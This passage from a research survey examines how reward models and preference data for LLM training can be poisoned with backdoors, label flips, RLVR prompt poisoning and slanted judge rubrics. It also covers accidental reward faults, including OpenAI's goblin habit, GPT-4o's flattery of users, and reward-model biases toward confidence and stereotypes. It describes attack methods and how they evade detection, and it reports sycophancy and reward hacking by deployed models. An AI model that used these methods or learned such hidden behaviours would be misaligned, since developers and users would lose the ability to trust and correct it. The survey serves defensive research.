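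In two-stage RLHF, this analysis covers only the first stage. If the reward model is also linear in fixed features, each flip again pushes its weights by a fixed amount. But the policy trained on that reward model also depends on the learning algorithm, the drift penalty and the kind of policy, so the number of flips no longer determines how far the final policy can move. That fits the early experiments, where badly corrupted reward models sometimes did not corrupt the policy, while a mildly corrupted one did.

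The guarantees don't fully cover real DPO either. In a neural network, the effect of a flipped label on training changes as the weights change, so the calculation holds only near one setting of the weights. The tests on real preference data were also very small. In the test that compared clean and attacked policies, the researchers flipped seven of 50 labels and used fixed features from a small language model.

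### Attacks that need no reward model

DPO doesn't use a reward model, but it still trains on preference data, which can be poisoned. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO with the same dataset and kind of trigger as Rando and Tramèr. They corrupted either random preference pairs or pairs chosen for their influence on training. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the policy's answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, corrupting 0.5% of the pairs at random gave a rating of 2.26. Corrupting the most influential 0.5% gave 3.42, about the same as corrupting 4% at random (3.43).

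Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, which needed at least 4% of the data to be corrupted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves, and DPO needed about as much corruption when the pairs were random. Their attacker also needs a copy of the policy trained on clean data to find the influential pairs. Those pairs depend on the model, and Llama's had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's. But when Rando and Tramèr corrupted only the most harmful conversations, it hardly helped the attack on their reward model, so choosing the pairs carefully does seem to help more against DPO.

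Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoned DPO policies became more harmful as β fell. This appears to conflict with Yang, Xu and Lai's finding that a smaller β weakens each flip, but their result holds the clean data's resistance fixed. In practice, a smaller β also lets the policy move further from its starting model, and this seems to matter more. The odds formula is consistent with this, since halving β squares the multiplier.

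*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also planted a DPO backdoor that needs no odd word and activates when an angry user makes a violent request. It generalised to angry phrases absent from the training data better than backdoors with fixed triggers did, and blocking a list of suspicious words would not stop it.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generation, compared attacks with and without a reward model. Repeated reinforcement learning amplified a small bias in the reward model, but DPO was about as vulnerable because the false preferences shaped the policy directly. Removing the reward model eliminates one place where a fault can hide, but also a stage that sometimes keeps the fault from reaching the policy.

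Exact checks don't prevent poisoning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 questions and did not change the verifier. Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable question with a harmful request, so that the policy lost the reward for a correct answer if it refused. The verifier graded the answers accurately but could not take the harmful part into account. The table gives the results for training on maths, with the trigger present in the harmful requests.

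| Policy | Harmful answers, clean training | Harmful answers, poisoned training | Maths score, clean | Maths score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

A developer who watched only the maths scores would see nothing wrong. The policies also stayed about as safe as the clean ones when the trigger was absent. The poisoned share of about 2% is lower than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed, but the policies, triggers and attacks all differ, so the comparison is not good evidence that exact checks are easier to exploit than reward models. The experiment does show that a trustworthy reward source is not enough if the developer takes prompts from strangers.

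### Judges, and the rubrics they follow

Judges can have backdoors too. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to an attacker's model. With 10% corrupted, toxicity judges passed toxic prompts 89% of the time. The attacker in this study wants to win an evaluation, so it controls both the judge and the model being evaluated. The results don't show how much of the judge's bias a new policy would learn during training.

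An attacker may be able to bias a judge without changing its weights or training data. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing only the wording of a rubric shifted a judge's preferences, and the shift carried over into DPO training. A team that downloads a judge therefore has to trust its rubric as well as its weights. People can read a rubric, but a slightly slanted one may look reasonable.

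### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Later training with an honest reward may not undo earlier poisoning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) took an agent that had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding task completion. After two passes, the trigger still worked 99.7% of the time.

Duan and colleagues saw the opposite with images. They had taught a model to draw Donald Trump when a prompt asked for a joker, and training with a clean reward model gradually weakened this behaviour. The results probably differ because their clean training used many prompts about jokers, so the reward model could give the unwanted pictures low scores. None of the 200 customer-service tasks contained the trigger, so the agent never showed the bad behaviour and never lost reward for it. Even if the agent had shown it, a reward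 that measures only task completion would not have penalised harmful steps along the way.

This limits how much a developer can expect from a safe final stage. An unpoisoned reward model can correct behaviour that appears during training, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it in the prompts.

### Random errors and targeted ones

Random errors in the reward partly cancel out, so training can tolerate many of them. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but training still favors correct answers. In general, an error rate of e leaves a gap of 1 − 2e, which reaches zero only when half of the verdicts are wrong.

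A checker could instead be right about every answer except those to prompts with a trigger, where it is always wrong. If 50 of 10,000 answers are to triggered prompts, this checker makes 50 errors and is 99.5% accurate, while the careless checker makes about 1,000 and is 90% accurate. The checker with the trigger is still far more dangerous, because the gap on triggered prompts is −1, so training rewards exactly the wrong answers.

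The same distinction appears in the odds formula, where fresh random errors leave b at zero because they change individual scores but add nothing on average to any one behaviour. The assumption of fresh errors fits a scalar reward model less well, because the model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer. Reward hacking can therefore occur even if nobody planted a fault.

Ordinary judges make errors that are neither random nor malicious. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges to mark answers against rubrics. Three much more expensive models then graded the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open judge, scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge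 in each test.

A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted how well it would train a policy. On one set of medical questions, gpt-oss-20b agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, while Grok's scored 0.46. Very weak judges did harm, and one left the smallest policy worse than before training. Qwen3-8B also trained a policy badly when it judged its own answers, though it agreed fairly well with the expensive models.

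Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors caused these failures. Their results should reassure developers who worry about a slightly inaccurate judge, but they are not evidence of resistance to attack. An attacker can choose errors that all push in the same direction and keep them rare enough that the judge looks better than an unpoisoned competitor.

### Looking for a poisoned reward model

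The usual accuracy tests don't reveal this poisoning. Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.1% on clean pairs before poisoning and 74.1% with a tenth of its training data corrupted. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones, and Shi and colleagues' model lost a quarter of a point. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore no evidence that a reward checkpoint is free of backdoors.

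Inspecting the data is not much easier. Harmful prompts belong in a safety dataset, so their presence isn't evidence of poisoning, and Baumgärtner and colleagues' planted answers closely resembled the good ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that doesn't need to identify false labels. It removes the pairs with the most influence on training, or limits their effect. Removal works best when the attacker has concentrated on influential pairs, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, but it also discards honest data. Someone who downloads a finished reward model can't use this defence because they don't have the training pairs.

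Most attempts at detection look at the policy instead. Rando and Tramèr released poisoned models for others to study, and these proved to be difficult test cases. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) searches for triggers that make a model produce a fixed response with unusual confidence. The RLHF backdoor makes the model harmful in general rather than producing a fixed response, so the method would need major changes to find the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses one of the same policies to illustrate why such backdoors are hard to detect with methods based on a network's internal activity. Neither study looks for the fault in the reward model used to train the policy.

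A second reward model from an unrelated source may be the most practical check for poisoning. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among their poisoned policy's answers, it rarely selected the planted ones until most of the answers were planted. A developer could compare the two models' highest-scoring answers during training and read the cases where they disagree most. This would probably catch a strong bias toward a brand, but it would miss a trigger that never appears in the prompts, and it would fail if both models were trained on the same corrupted data.

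The researchers in these experiments made their own poisoned reward models rather than tampering with a checkpoint that developers download, such as Skywork's. They also did not train a current large policy. The largest language-model policy in any of the attacks had 14 billion parameters, while Rufus-Air has 106 billion. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict what would happen at 106 billion.

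The closest thing to a direct test comes from robotics-style control. *When the World Lies* (2026) poisons a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that a controller can plan or practise without carrying them out. The attacker supplies only the checkpoint, and the victim uses clean data, an unaltered objective and an ordinary evaluation. The controller still learned the planted behaviour. On the paper's diagnostic tests, three of the four poisoned checkpoints fell within the usual variation between clean models.

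That makes an attack through a downloaded reward model more plausible, but an attacker can do more with a world model, which supplies the whole imagined environment in which the controller acts. A reward model supplies only one number per answer, and it can reinforce a behavior only after the policy produces it. To test how much this difference matters, researchers could plant a harmless preference in a copy of a popular reward model and give it to a team that uses its own prompts and a large policy.

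## Reward faults that spread without an attacker

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its rewards had favoured metaphors about goblins. Nobody had planted this preference, but the case resembles a harmless poisoning test on a large commercial model. None of the attack experiments included such a test. Other accidental faults come from a badly balanced set of rewards, the language model on which a reward model is built, or the reward model's training data.

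### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

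The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with Nerdy as without it.

The playful instructions explain only part of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher. This figure doesn't measure the size of the bonus, so outsiders can't use it in the odds formula for a false reward.

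OpenAI applied that reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without those instructions. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might also triple from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. Under the odds formula, the rate would not change where the reward never applied, so the habit evidently carried over from the rewarded prompts to others.

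The habit could also reach later models through their training data, because developers reuse a policy's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

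This is strong evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but weaker evidence of how much each route contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward or without the affected examples. OpenAI also mentions only a "reward signal" and doesn't describe its architecture, so the source could have been a scalar model, a judge with a rubric or something else. A judge asked to reward playfulness might well score references to goblins highly too.

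### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, a change in the mix of training rewards had made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of 25 April 2025 had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the primary reward signal that had limited flattery.

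Suppose a user shows the assistant a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, flattery earns more when

0.5w > 0.3(1 − w),

which means when w is above 0.375. Raising w from 30% to 40% is enough to reverse which answer training encourages, even though neither reward has changed. Meta's reward for heart reactions caused a similar problem when its weight was high.

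OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the change. The offline results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

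Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases.

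### Values that come from the base model

A reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built on, even after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model ranked possible one-word answers. Psychologists had already classified the words by whether they concern individual achievement (agency words, such as "success" and "skills") or relationships (communion words, such as "love" and "friends").

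The Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference is only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups' top tens. On average, the Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

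The ten models are not fully independent evidence, because Skywork made three of them and two others started from a Skywork reward model. Christian and colleagues ran a more convincing test by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With a different dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma model did, and still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

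The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p).

A positive score means Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is 0.35 · ln 6, or about 0.63. Multiplying by the average probability stops nonsense words from dominating the list because one tiny probability is a thousand times another. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The pretrained versions of the two small models already differed in this way in how they ranked the words, before any training as assistants.

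Two developers who both start from Llama could therefore get a similar bias even if they use completely separate preference data. A second reward model is also a weaker check for poisoning if it shares the first one's base. However, the main tests covered only one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the reward models. A policy trained to write long answers about careers or families might show the difference much less clearly.

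### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known faults. Three were from Skywork's second series, including the one that Apertus used in 2025 and the one that Amazon used for Rufus-Air. The others were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

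All five models scored answers partly on how confident the answers sounded. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they then often scored a confident wrong answer higher. All five also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A policy trained on such scores could learn to stop expressing uncertainty.

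The developers of several of the newer models tried to remove an older bias towards long answers and seem to have overcorrected. On school maths problems, the DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while these newer models penalised them and more often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long. All five models also favoured some positions in a list of options.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often each model gave its highest score to the suggested answer.

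| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column should be zero. Even the best model ranked the suggested wrong answer above the right one in almost a quarter of cases, although it had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion.

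The team's proposed correction leaves the reward model's weights alone and edits the list of numbers that represents an answer, just before the output layer turns it into a score. To find a bias such as length, they average the representations of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. They then replace each representation h with

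h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction. Setting α to 1 removes everything that lies along p.

In a simplified example, each representation has only two numbers, one for length and one for quality, and the output layer adds them. A long wrong answer with (3, 1) scores 4, and a short correct one with (0, 2) scores 2. Removing the length direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2), so the correct answer now scores higher, 2 to 1.

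The correction reduced the length and uncertainty biases in all five models, and clearly reduced position bias in three. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.8 points. When the length-corrected models each chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The right correction strength depends on the model, though. A related test measured whether the reward models gave high scores to stated confidence only when an answer was correct. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model.

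The method failed on sycophancy because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or did other damage. The researchers also found a weak bias for or against the writing styles of particular language models, which they considered unsuitable for a simple correction. They did not test whether policies learn any of these biases, so the results show only which faults a policy could exploit.

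### Stereotypes that cancel out in an average

An overall bias score can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* and studied five in depth. In one test, the models scored pairs of continuations, one stereotypical and one that contradicted the stereotype. Leading models favoured the contradicting continuation for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. A model that avoids the stereotype in 60 of 100 pairs about race and 40 of 100 about gender averages 50%, which looks neutral.

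Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to these biases. Across 24 models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated positively with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but negatively with avoiding stereotypes about gender (−0.37). A developer who picked a reward model by its rank might therefore get one with stronger gender stereotypes.

Measured bias also depends on the test. Of the five models studied in depth, the one with the least gender bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. On one set of everyday moral questions, adding an instruction to the prompt raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 39.4% to 99.6%. A low score on a social test may therefore reflect how the researchers worded the question. These biases, too, need confirmation in trained policies.

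### The pairs Skywork removed

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the roughly 80,000 public preference pairs used to train Skywork's first reward models. Nearly three quarters came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM, an earlier scalar reward model, had picked the winner in each Magpie pair, so any bias in its scores could pass to Skywork's models through the training labels.

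The Skywork team noticed one such bias in ArmoRM, which often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Before choosing which pairs to keep, the team subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion model. This changed the mix of pairs but not the labels, because both answers in a pair lost the same amount.

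Nathan Lambert, who works on RewardBench, then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that the training data shared long runs of words with 673 of the benchmark's prompts, about four fifths of them in maths and code. Most of the overlap came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated from an empty chat template. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which it then reproduced. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and released the cleaned data as version 0.2.

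After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap was probably not the reason for their high ranks, although the retraining also used a new validation set to decide when to stop. Still, other developers had quickly adopted the first version, and in October 2024 at least five of the top twelve models on RewardBench had some connection to it.

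| Model | Rank | Connection to version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 3 | Trained on it |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | A generative judge whose description refers to it for part of the data |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 8 | Started from Skywork's Llama reward model and trained an added component on it |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 9 | Also started from Skywork's Llama reward model and trained an added component on it |
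| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | Trained on it |

The fault could therefore spread through the data or through the weights of a finished reward model. Skywork's judge shows that moving to generative models doesn't necessarily avoid it. Removing the pairs from the dataset didn't fix existing checkpoints. Dorka, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, marked a QRM model as an old version and pointed users to a replacement trained on the cleaned data, but anyone who had already downloaded the old one would have had to notice the change.

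Tracing the data depended on what developers had written about their models. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, a contributor, arielgera, proposed flagging two more models because their pages named version 0.1 as training data. Someone replied that the models' developer had just said they were not contaminated. The maintainers accepted the change, but no one in the discussion established which account was right.

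Nobody outside Skywork could repeat Lambert's check on the second series, because Skywork did not release those models' preference data. Zhilin Wang tried an indirect test in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). One benchmark tells models to repeat their chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing this instruction should hardly affect a reward model's accuracy, but it lowered the score of Skywork's flagship, which had trained on 40 million pairs, by 13.6 points. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship had probably overfitted to the benchmark's format, though with only 154 questions the evidence is modest. The second-series models that Apertus and Amazon chose were both among the four with smaller losses.

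### Accidents compared with attacks

The OpenAI cases show that a reward fault can get through a large developer's full training and testing. This makes it more plausible that a deliberate fault could too, particularly one that rewards a broad preference such as praise for a brand. The goblin case suggests that an attacker might need to influence the reward on only a small share of prompts for a habit to appear on others.

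Accidental faults provide almost no evidence of how often training would preserve a narrow link between a secret trigger and a behaviour. People noticed the goblins because they turned up in ordinary conversations, whereas an attacker who wants a backdoor needs the behaviour to stay hidden until the trigger appears. The attack experiments are better evidence on this point, even though they used smaller policies.

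The known accidents are the ones that somebody noticed. OpenAI took months to find the cause of the "goblin" accident, even though the word is odd and easy to search for. A slight preference for one company among several reasonable recommendations would be much harder to spot. OpenAI's method of comparing scores with and without a word needs only the scores, so it would work on a downloaded reward model, but somebody has to suspect the right word first. The correction that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues propose has the same limitation, because finding the direction of a bias requires examples of it.

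Accidents also can't show how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, or whether the corrupted data would survive a developer's filters. Skywork kept safety pairs only if an earlier version of its reward model already ranked them correctly, which would probably have removed many crudely reversed labels. The Magpie pairs had no comparable check. ArmoRM's scores decided both which answer won and which of these pairs Skywork kept, so a fault planted in ArmoRM could have passed through undetected.

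## How far open models depend on the same few reward checkpoints

Researchers rely heavily on scalar reward models from one company, Skywork, and several groups have used the same checkpoint. Developers of released chat models seem to share checkpoints much less often. More of them build their reward models on the same base model, usually one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A poisoned checkpoint affects only the people who use it, but a fault in a base model or preference dataset can spread to many reward models that look separate.

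### Downloads and citations

On 27 July 2026, Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded 30-day download totals for five reward models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. They also counted citations of the models' technical reports.

| Reward model | Downloads in 30 days | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77,305 | 318 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 42,101 | 400 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 634 | 417 |
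| Eurus-RM-7B | 437 | 208 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 84 | No paper of its own |

At about the same time, LxzGordon's download page for *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a reward model built on one of Skywork's, showed 62,006 downloads in a month. These counts are for Skywork's first series, not the second, V2, which Amazon used for Rufus-Air and the Apertus team used in 2025.

A reward model's download count measures requests for its files, not how many chat models were trained with it. A test suite that fetches a reward model every night on three machines adds about 90 downloads a month without training anything. CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, a component of a toolkit for building AI agents, downloads a Skywork model to score messages. Others download reward models to filter data or run benchmarks.

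*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. The most-referenced one appeared 976 times in 350 projects, but that count is a very misleading measure of its popularity because it is a dummy model that developers use mainly in automated tests.

Download counts can also understate a model's influence. Amazon needed only one copy of Skywork's model to score about 111,000 answers for Rufus-Air. Hugging Face's count also leaves out copies downloaded from ModelScope, a Chinese site where Skywork also publishes.

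Citations are an even poorer measure of use. The InternLM2 report has the most citations of the five, probably because it describes a whole family of language models, but hardly anyone downloads its reward model. Researchers also cite reward models that they criticise or use only for comparison.

### How Skywork built its second series

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four start from Alibaba's Qwen3 and four from Meta's Llama 3.1 or 3.2, and all use the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The team trained seven of them on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. It trained the eighth, an experimental version, also on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

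The pool came from more than 40 public sources, and language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of it. The team began with Skywork's own cleaned dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Human annotators checked labels with the help of search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

The team then trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each of these, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If it gave the correct answer a probability p of winning, the number of pairs retrieved was

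k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

Three similar pairs were therefore added when the probability was 0.7, and one when it was 0.95. Several language models, given similar human-checked examples, labelled the new pairs. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The remaining pairs went through a second stage without human annotators. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair needed no new label. Otherwise, language models labeled it. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the rest. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model or the language models.

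Human checking seems to have been important. In a test on the first round, it raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1.

An attacker could get past these filters by submitting correctly labeled pairs in which only the better answer mentions the attacker's brand. The reward model could then learn to associate the brand with quality.

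The size of the dataset offers some protection. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and 0.5% of 26 million pairs is 130,000. This comparison assumes that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned pairs, which may not be true.

### Shared data and weights

Reward models with different names and developers may be closely related. The table shows how six models or series connect to Skywork's first series.

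| Reward model | Language model underneath | Connection to Skywork's first series |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 | Its scores labelled most of the training pairs |
| URM | Llama 3.1 | Starts from the weights of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model |
| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 | Trained on the cleaned pairs, with GPT-4o's estimate of how much better each chosen answer was |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Used the cleaned pairs to start its data selection |
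| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | Llama 3 | No direct connection; its training dataset also went into V2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2 | None known; trained on 2.4 million unpublished pairs |

URM is the model most closely related to Skywork's. Miao, Liang and Du (2026) explain in *AdaJudge* that URM's added component scores several qualities separately and estimates uncertainty. A backdoor in Skywork's original weights could still have carried over to URM. INF-ORM has its own weights, so it could have inherited a fault in Skywork's preference pairs but not one planted only in Skywork's finished model.

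V2 is less closely connected to the first series. The 80,000 starting pairs make up about 0.3% of the final data, and human annotators rechecked labels in that set. But those pairs helped determine which others the team collected, so their influence may be somewhat larger than their share.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or were trained on very similar data. They see this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

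Even researchers who look for diversity can easily miss the problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM, 2025) used three reward models as judges, selected partly for their different base models. One was a Skywork V2 model built on Qwen, another was an older Skywork model built on Gemma, and the third was INF-ORM, built on Llama, but Skywork's 80,000 pairs played a part in training all three.

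Shared data makes agreement between judges less informative. If three independent judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, they will all be wrong together on only 0.8%. But if half of each judge's errors come from the same faulty labels, all three will be wrong together on at least 10%.

### Research that uses one scorer

Yin and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues, and the RLVRR paper all used the same checkpoint, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in their training comparisons. Three of the four existing reward models that Miao and colleagues chose for comparison were Skywork models or URM.

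Some researchers also treat Skywork's scores as ground truth. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) proposed training on rankings instead of pairs. Five language models answered each prompt from a public dataset, and the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the answers. The researchers sorted the answers by score and kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these rankings.

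One measure of success was how well a trained policy reproduced the correct order, as defined by Skywork. This compares training methods fairly, because they all had the same target. But a high score means agreement with Skywork, which is not always agreement with people. For example, Skywork's reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones, so a policy that learned to sound confident would get a higher score.

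Few people will use these small policies as assistants, so a corrupted reward model would mostly damage research findings. Different groups might confirm one another's results only because they had all used the same reward model.

### Counting the sources behind released models

Seven of the chat models in the earlier table of reported reward sources, together with Rufus-Air and the two versions of Apertus, make a sample of ten. A simple count of sources would treat one used by eight models the same as one used by a single model. The effective number corrects for this:

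effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares).

If two sources each have half of the models, the result is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one source has 90% and the other 10%, the result is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because nearly all the models depend on one source.

Each model is counted once here, under its main scorer for general chat. That was Skywork's model for the first Apertus, where it handled 84% of the prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B for Apertus 1.5, where it scored the online training of both sizes.

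| Grouped by | Number of models in each group | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | At most two share one | 8.3 or 10 |
| Supplier of the finished scorer | NVIDIA 5, Skywork 2, Alibaba 1, DeepSeek 1, OpenAI 1 | 3.1 |
| Language model underneath | Qwen 5, Llama 1, DeepSeek 1, gpt-oss 1, unclear 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 may have reused NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, the only checkpoint that might be shared. If so, there are nine sources, and the effective number is 1/(0.2² + 8 × 0.1²), or 8.3. Otherwise, there are ten sources.

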